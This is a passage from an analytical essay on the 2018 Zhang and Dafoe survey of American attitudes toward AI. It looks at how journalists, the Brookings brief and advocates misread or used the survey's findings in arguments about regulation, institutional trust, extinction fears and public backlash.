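Pollsters now ask more directly about AI and human survival. In a Quinnipiac University poll from September 2026, cited in Roser's article for Our World in Data, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

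This figure and the 63% in that month's Politico poll who saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity are five or six times the 12% from 2018, but most of the difference could come from the questions. Respondents in 2018 had to choose the single outcome they expected, while those in 2026 only had to be concerned about a possibility or accept that it was real. A person who sees a 5% chance of extinction, like the median researcher in 2023, could reasonably answer yes to both newer questions and still have chosen "on balance good" in 2018. Americans have become more negative about AI in general since then, so fear of extinction has probably grown too, but these polls can't show by how much.

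Asking for a probability doesn't remove the problem. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

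## How the findings were used in policy arguments

Zhang and Dafoe asked readers to interpret their results cautiously and made few recommendations. Journalists, researchers and campaigners still drew conclusions from the survey, mainly about whether governments should regulate AI, who should oversee it, and what might happen if the public turned against it.

### The press in January 2019

Hao (2019) covered the report for *MIT Technology Review* on January 10, 2019, in *Americans want to regulate AI but don’t trust anyone to do it*. Hao wrote that Americans overwhelmingly agreed that AI "should be regulated", but the survey question was only about careful management. Hao described the result accurately later in the article, but the headline presented support for careful management as support for regulation.

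The rest of the headline comes from a statement that no institution was trusted by more than 50% of respondents "to develop and manage AI responsibly". This statement combines two questions. Hao may have taken the combination from the report's summary, where GovAI mentions only in a footnote that the survey asked the questions separately.

Low figures for every institution also don't show that Americans trusted no one. One person may trust only universities and another only the military, so each institution can fall short of 50% even if everybody trusts somebody. On average, 33% of respondents had confidence in any given institution to manage AI, and each person rated five. If confidence in one institution had nothing to do with confidence in another, the share of people without confidence in any of their five would be

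(1 − 0.33)⁵ ≈ 0.14

or about 14%. The true share is probably higher, because people who distrust one institution tend to distrust others. The individual answers in the public data could show how much higher.

The magazine seems to have corrected the article's subheading. In an early copy on an Italian mailing list, the subheading read that the public thought "AI is likely to cause more harm than good". In a copy that FOPL (2019), a Canadian library organization, posted on January 14, "AI" is replaced with "human-level AI". The second version is closer to the survey, whose question about good and bad outcomes covered only high-level machine intelligence. It still overstates the result, since 34% expected a bad outcome, 27% expected a good one, and the rest were neutral or didn't know.

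Axios' *America is split over advancing artificial intelligence* (2019) reported that 41% supported developing AI and added that this left "a lot of other people opposing it", although only 22% opposed it and nearly two thirds of those who didn't support it were neutral or unsure. Axios also pointed out that support was lowest among people who were unlikely to design AI and likely to suffer from it, such as low-wage workers. Dafoe told Axios that "there's a real risk that there could be a political backlash".

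Bloomberg's story focused on trust. Printed in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *US military trusted more than Google, Facebook to develop AI* (2019), it said that people had the most faith in the military, although universities scored just as well. It also described respondents as judging whether Microsoft could create AI "that wouldn't pose risks". The survey question was whether an institution would develop AI in the public's best interests, and someone could trust the military to do that and still expect its AI to be dangerous. Bloomberg predicted that the military's score would surprise Silicon Valley. This was a fair guess, since CSET's *Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine* found that only a minority of AI professionals trusted the military to develop AI in the public interest.

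Kelsey Piper covered the survey for Vox and discussed it on the American radio program Marketplace, in an interview published as *Will AI help humanity?* (Ryssdal, Purser and McHenry, 2019). Piper linked the public's doubts to experts' warning that AI safety research was falling behind research on making AI more capable. The survey didn't include a question about why people had doubts, so it provides no evidence for this link. Piper also mentioned an Amazon hiring tool that had favored men as an example of a troubling system. Reuters revealed the tool's bias in October 2018, four months after the fieldwork, so the news can't have influenced the answers.

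Shorter accounts contained simpler mistakes. The table compares the survey with an article by Packt Hub, a technology publisher's news site; a chart commentary by Statista, a data company; a news report carried by MacSurfer, a technology news aggregator; and Zhang's interview with the Future of Life Institute.

| Account | Claim | Survey result |
|---|---|---|
| Packt Hub | A majority supported developing AI | 41% supported it |
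| Statista | Americans ranked the "AI apocalypse" as more catastrophic than failure to address climate change | The average impact ratings were 2.29 and 2.25, a gap that chance could easily produce, and the AI item described widespread harm, not an apocalypse |
| MacSurfer | "Most respondents (29 percent)" were neutral on high-level machine intelligence | 29% were neutral and 31% supported it |
| Zhang | 15% expected an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence | 12% did |

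Zhang may have been thinking of the question on global risks, in which about 15% expected AI's impact to be catastrophic. The mistakes don't all favor one side of the debate. The report on MacSurfer also pointed out that the survey didn't specify what form careful management should take, which Hao's article had missed.

### Zhang's brief for Brookings

The most detailed policy document to draw on the survey is Zhang's own brief for a Brookings series on AI governance, *Public opinion lessons for AI regulation*. It begins with the finding that 84% of Americans thought AI should be carefully managed. That figure is for the version of the statement that mentioned only AI, while the more familiar 82% combines all three versions.

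Zhang didn't use this figure to argue for any particular law. Zhang mainly argues in the brief that Americans agree AI should be carefully managed but disagree about how to regulate specific uses of it. The brief examines three uses linked to problems that respondents had considered likely or important.

Zhang cited a Pew survey in which 56% of adults trusted law enforcement with facial recognition. Trust was lower among Black Americans, Democrats and people under 30. Zhang expected national support for police use to make federal restrictions difficult but thought that cities and states could act. San Francisco and three other cities had already banned police from using the technology, and in a poll sponsored by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), 79% of Massachusetts voters supported a moratorium on government use. The two polls are weak evidence that Massachusetts differs from the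 country, because their questions differed and the ACLU was campaigning for a moratorium.

Zhang expected disagreement between the parties to prevent regulation of the algorithms that select content for social media. Democrats wanted to stop online manipulation and protect privacy, while Republicans objected to what they saw as bias against conservatives. Fifty-four percent of Republicans and 20% of Democrats thought it very likely that platforms censored political views. Zhang also cited the 2018 finding that Americans trusted tech companies more than the federal government to manage AI. This is consistent with a public that wants companies held accountable but disagrees about how to do it.

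A slim majority of Americans opposed the use of autonomous weapons in 2019. Zhang argued that campaigners might achieve more by mobilizing machine learning researchers than by persuading the public, because researchers build the key components. Zhang's main example was the protest by Google engineers that ended the company's work on Project Maven.

The survey's lead author treated public opinion as one influence among several, and sometimes a minor one. The three cases rely mostly on other polls about the particular technology and make little use of the 2018 data. General worry about surveillance is a poor guide to opinion on a specific use. Respondents ranked AI surveillance among the problems most likely to affect Americans, yet most adults in the Pew survey trusted the police with one of its main tools.

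The brief simplifies two of the survey's results. It lists false content online among the problems rated most important, but that problem ranked near the top only because Zhang and Dafoe combined importance with likelihood. The brief also says that explaining the risks of an arms race can reduce support for military AI, although the effect in the experiment was small and uncertain.

### Handbooks, libraries and advocates

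In the 2021 handbook chapter, Zhang cites the survey as evidence of a "widespread consensus" in the United States and the EU that AI needs careful management. Zhang also uses the difference in support between high earners (59%) and low earners (33%) to show that people of lower social status trust AI less. Support is not quite the same as trust, however, and Zhang writes only that such questions could be measuring general trust. According to Zhang, a central flaw in this kind of research is that it often asks about AI without saying where or how someone would use it. The question on support for AI in Zhang's own survey has this flaw.

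The SME Finance Forum, a network for small-business finance, lists the report in its online library. Its summary says that the average respondent did not have "a fair amount of confidence" in any of the institutions. This is more accurate than Hao's version, because the highest average was 1.56 on a scale where 2 means a fair amount of confidence.

In February 2023, the survey was cited in *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Stein-Perlman listed it with two other earlier polls and reported, without figures, only its finding that people were concerned about privacy, surveillance and cyberattacks. Stein-Perlman concluded that the main obstacle to a good government response was no longer "making people care enough about AI to act at all", and that the task was now to help officials and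 other decision-makers understand the problem and find useful things to do.

The survey supports this conclusion only in part. Respondents cared about privacy and cyberattacks, but Stein-Perlman's list leaves out that they considered harm from AI less likely than almost every other global risk. Concern about data privacy could lead to a privacy law without making anyone care about accidents with advanced AI. Stein-Perlman had stronger evidence in a new Monmouth University poll, in which 55% favored a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

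Policy writers cite the survey's June 2018 answers in different ways, so a reader could mistake them for three separate findings. Stein-Perlman labels the survey "GovAI 2019", after its year of publication, the brief dates it to 2018, and the handbook chapter cites the 2020 paper for the American half of the consensus it describes. The dates matter because opinion on AI can change a lot in a year. Opposition to facial recognition software rose by 16 percentage points between 2018 and 2019, according to Morning Consult figures in the Brookings brief.

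No official decision can be shown to rest on the survey, though officials may have read it without citing it. The European Commission's AI Alliance, an online forum for discussing AI policy, listed Zhang and Dafoe's report in its library and quoted their call for caution, but none of their results. In a comment below the entry, a reader, Norbert Jastroch, wrote that the answers on trust showed "a remarkable level of uncertainty" and that Europeans should remember this in their own work on trusted AI.

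### From careful management to regulation

Hao's headline implies an argument that Stein-Perlman makes with more evidence. Its premises are that most people want AI managed, that proper management requires government rules, and that a democratic government should do what most people want. The 2018 survey supports only the first.

An earlier poll, conducted by Morning Consult in 2017, is better evidence that Americans want AI regulation than the Oxford survey's 82% figure. Of the 2,200 Americans polled, 71% supported national regulation of AI and 67% supported international regulation, as Scherer (2017) reported in *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation Though Respondents Admit Limited Knowledge*.

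The title of Scherer's article contains an objection to both polls. If nearly half of the respondents were unfamiliar with AI, their opinions may have been weak and easy to change. However, 37% strongly supported national regulation and only 4% strongly opposed it, a wider gap than one would expect from people with no real view. But ticking "strongly" takes no effort, and few respondents would have heard the case against regulation.

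Pollsters can reduce this problem by informing people first. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) briefed respondents on the debate over the government's role in AI and the general approaches the government could take, then asked about specific proposals. Thirty-five percent had read or heard little or nothing about the concerns in the briefing, so it probably affected many answers. The results of such a survey depend on how fairly the researchers describe each side, but they are closer to a considered opinion than agreement with a single sentence is.

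A government can't tell from public concern alone which policy to choose. In a study cited by Dreksler and colleagues, 72% of Americans accepted military missiles that search for and destroy targets autonomously, but only 17% did if no human had to authorize the attack. Someone who wants AI "managed" could be in either majority. A general question about regulation would not have shown that most people's answers depended on whether a human had to approve the attack.

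Both parties can support regulation but disagree about what it should do. Shawn Patterson Jr. of the Annenberg Public Policy Center said of its 2026 results that "the demand for regulation is not a partisan issue", because majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little. This can be consistent with Zhang's expectation of deadlock over social media. In 2019, Democrats and Republicans were both dissatisfied with the platforms but wanted different things done about it.

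Campaigners now rely on newer polls about more specific policies. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), three quarters of 2,000 adults wanted strong regulation and preferred oversight like that of pharmaceuticals to industry self-regulation. The institute campaigns for such rules, and its poll contrasted them with self-regulation, which many people distrust. Even so, the poll gives legislators a model to consider, which the 2018 question did not.

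### From distrust to independent bodies

A second argument is that governments should create a new or independent body to oversee AI, because the survey found that neither the government nor companies had the confidence of most Americans. This argument rests on two assumptions, that oversight works only when the public trusts the overseer and that people would trust such a body more.

The 2018 answers on managing AI support the argument's starting point, with 27% confident in the federal government and 42% in tech companies. The argument's other steps are weaker. A regulator needs legal powers and competent staff, and it may work well even if the public doesn't like it much. The survey also had no question about any proposed new regulator, so it can't show that people would trust one more than existing agencies.

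The same figures could support different policies. Tech companies scored 15 percentage points higher than the federal government, so an opponent of government regulation could argue that the public would rather let the industry regulate itself. The case for a new body depends on reading both scores as too low.

That gap has probably narrowed. Brookings' *How Americans’ confidence in technology firms has dropped* compared polls from 2018 and 2021 that asked about government, nonprofit and commercial institutions. Average confidence scores for Facebook, Amazon and Google each fell by 13% to 18%, the steepest falls in the poll. Citing the 2018 figures without their date may therefore overstate current trust in companies.

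Supporters of independent oversight can point to the Partnership on AI and scientific organizations, which scored about 10 percentage points above governments as managers of AI. They can also cite Sargent and colleagues, who found that partnerships were popular when respondents had to choose between institutions. These results make it plausible that people would welcome the involvement of someone other than officials or companies. But they support having an existing agency hire outside testers as much as creating a new institution, a difference that matters a great deal to legislators.

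### Fear of advanced AI outside expert circles

Piper's coverage and Zhang's podcast interview both suggested that worry about human extinction by AI extended beyond a few philosophers and engineers, though in 2019 it was easy to dismiss as their preoccupation. Zhang said that survey respondents without a technical background were more concerned about AI safety than those with one, contrary to what people might expect. Zhang wanted researchers and policymakers to take the public's worries seriously and invest much more in preventing bad outcomes.

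The claim that at least some non-specialists expected disaster needs very little evidence. The 12% of respondents who expected an "extremely bad" outcome from high-level machine intelligence represent about 30 million American adults, far more than the number of people who study AI.

It is less clear that the 12% feared the same thing as the experts, because the answer they chose mentioned extinction only as a possibility. On other questions, respondents ranked AI low among global risks and catastrophic AI failures last in importance among the 13 problems. Those questions concerned the next ten years, whereas the 12% were judging the long run, so the answers do not contradict each other. But fear of a distant outcome is a weak reason for urgent legislation.

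Some campaigners hoped that warnings about extinction would turn such fears into political pressure. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings after the release of ChatGPT increased public interest in regulating AI. It argues that people react badly to being told about existential risk, and that campaigners may do better to talk about concrete harms. This conflicts with Stein-Perlman's view that the public already cares enough. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because people may tell a pollster they are worried without looking for information, writing to a legislator or changing their vote.

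Events in September 2026 count somewhat against the skeptical view. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused leading AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's head of alignment science agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance of this within a decade at more than 10%. By the next day, politicians of both parties in Washington had expressed alarm. They were reacting to insiders and a recent security incident, so the episode shows that warnings of catastrophe can move politicians, at least briefly, but not that the public had demanded action.

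### The warning of a backlash

According to Hao's report, Dafoe said in January 2019 that there was no consensus in favor of developing advanced AI, and that people might therefore come to see its development as illegitimate. This warning depends on the assumption that people with no firm commitment to a technology will turn against it once it harms or frightens them, and that their opposition can then slow it down. Nuclear power and genetically modified food show that this can happen.

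Weak public support for AI might just as well have led to indifference as to the backlash Dafoe warned of. Only 13% of respondents strongly supported developing AI and 9% strongly opposed it, so more than three quarters had no strong view. People who care little about an issue rarely protest, and companies have introduced many products that the public never endorsed. Dafoe also didn't say when the backlash would come or what would count as one, which makes his warning hard to test.

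Later developments mostly support Dafoe. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose sharply in 2023 and has stayed near half. By September 2026, Axios was describing an AI backlash over lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area and 21% supported them. The backlash has given communities a reason to resist the construction that AI companies depend on, even though most Americans now use AI.

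The survey was less useful for predicting the causes of the backlash or who would join it. Respondents in 2018 were most worried about surveillance, privacy, manipulation and cyber attacks, and the questionnaire didn't mention electricity or data centers. Axios had expected resistance from Republicans and older people, among others. Democrats and young adults had been more supportive than those groups in 2018, but by 2026 they were among the most worried.

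Others have since made similar arguments. In an article for Brookings, the researchers behind the AI SHARE database of polls wrote that neglecting the public's views "may be a strategic error" for technologists and policymakers, whatever their goals. Eileen Yam of Pew told Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that companies would want to know how people receive their products because of a possible "techlash".

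This version of the argument appeals to developers' self-interest, and a company could respond to it with better advertising. Dafoe also made a more demanding claim, that AI's benefits depend on "a broad legitimate consensus around what society is going to undertake". If that is right, developers and governments owe the public a say even when there is no risk of a backlash. A poll can show that such a consensus is missing, but it can't establish an obligation to seek one, which is a moral and political judgment.
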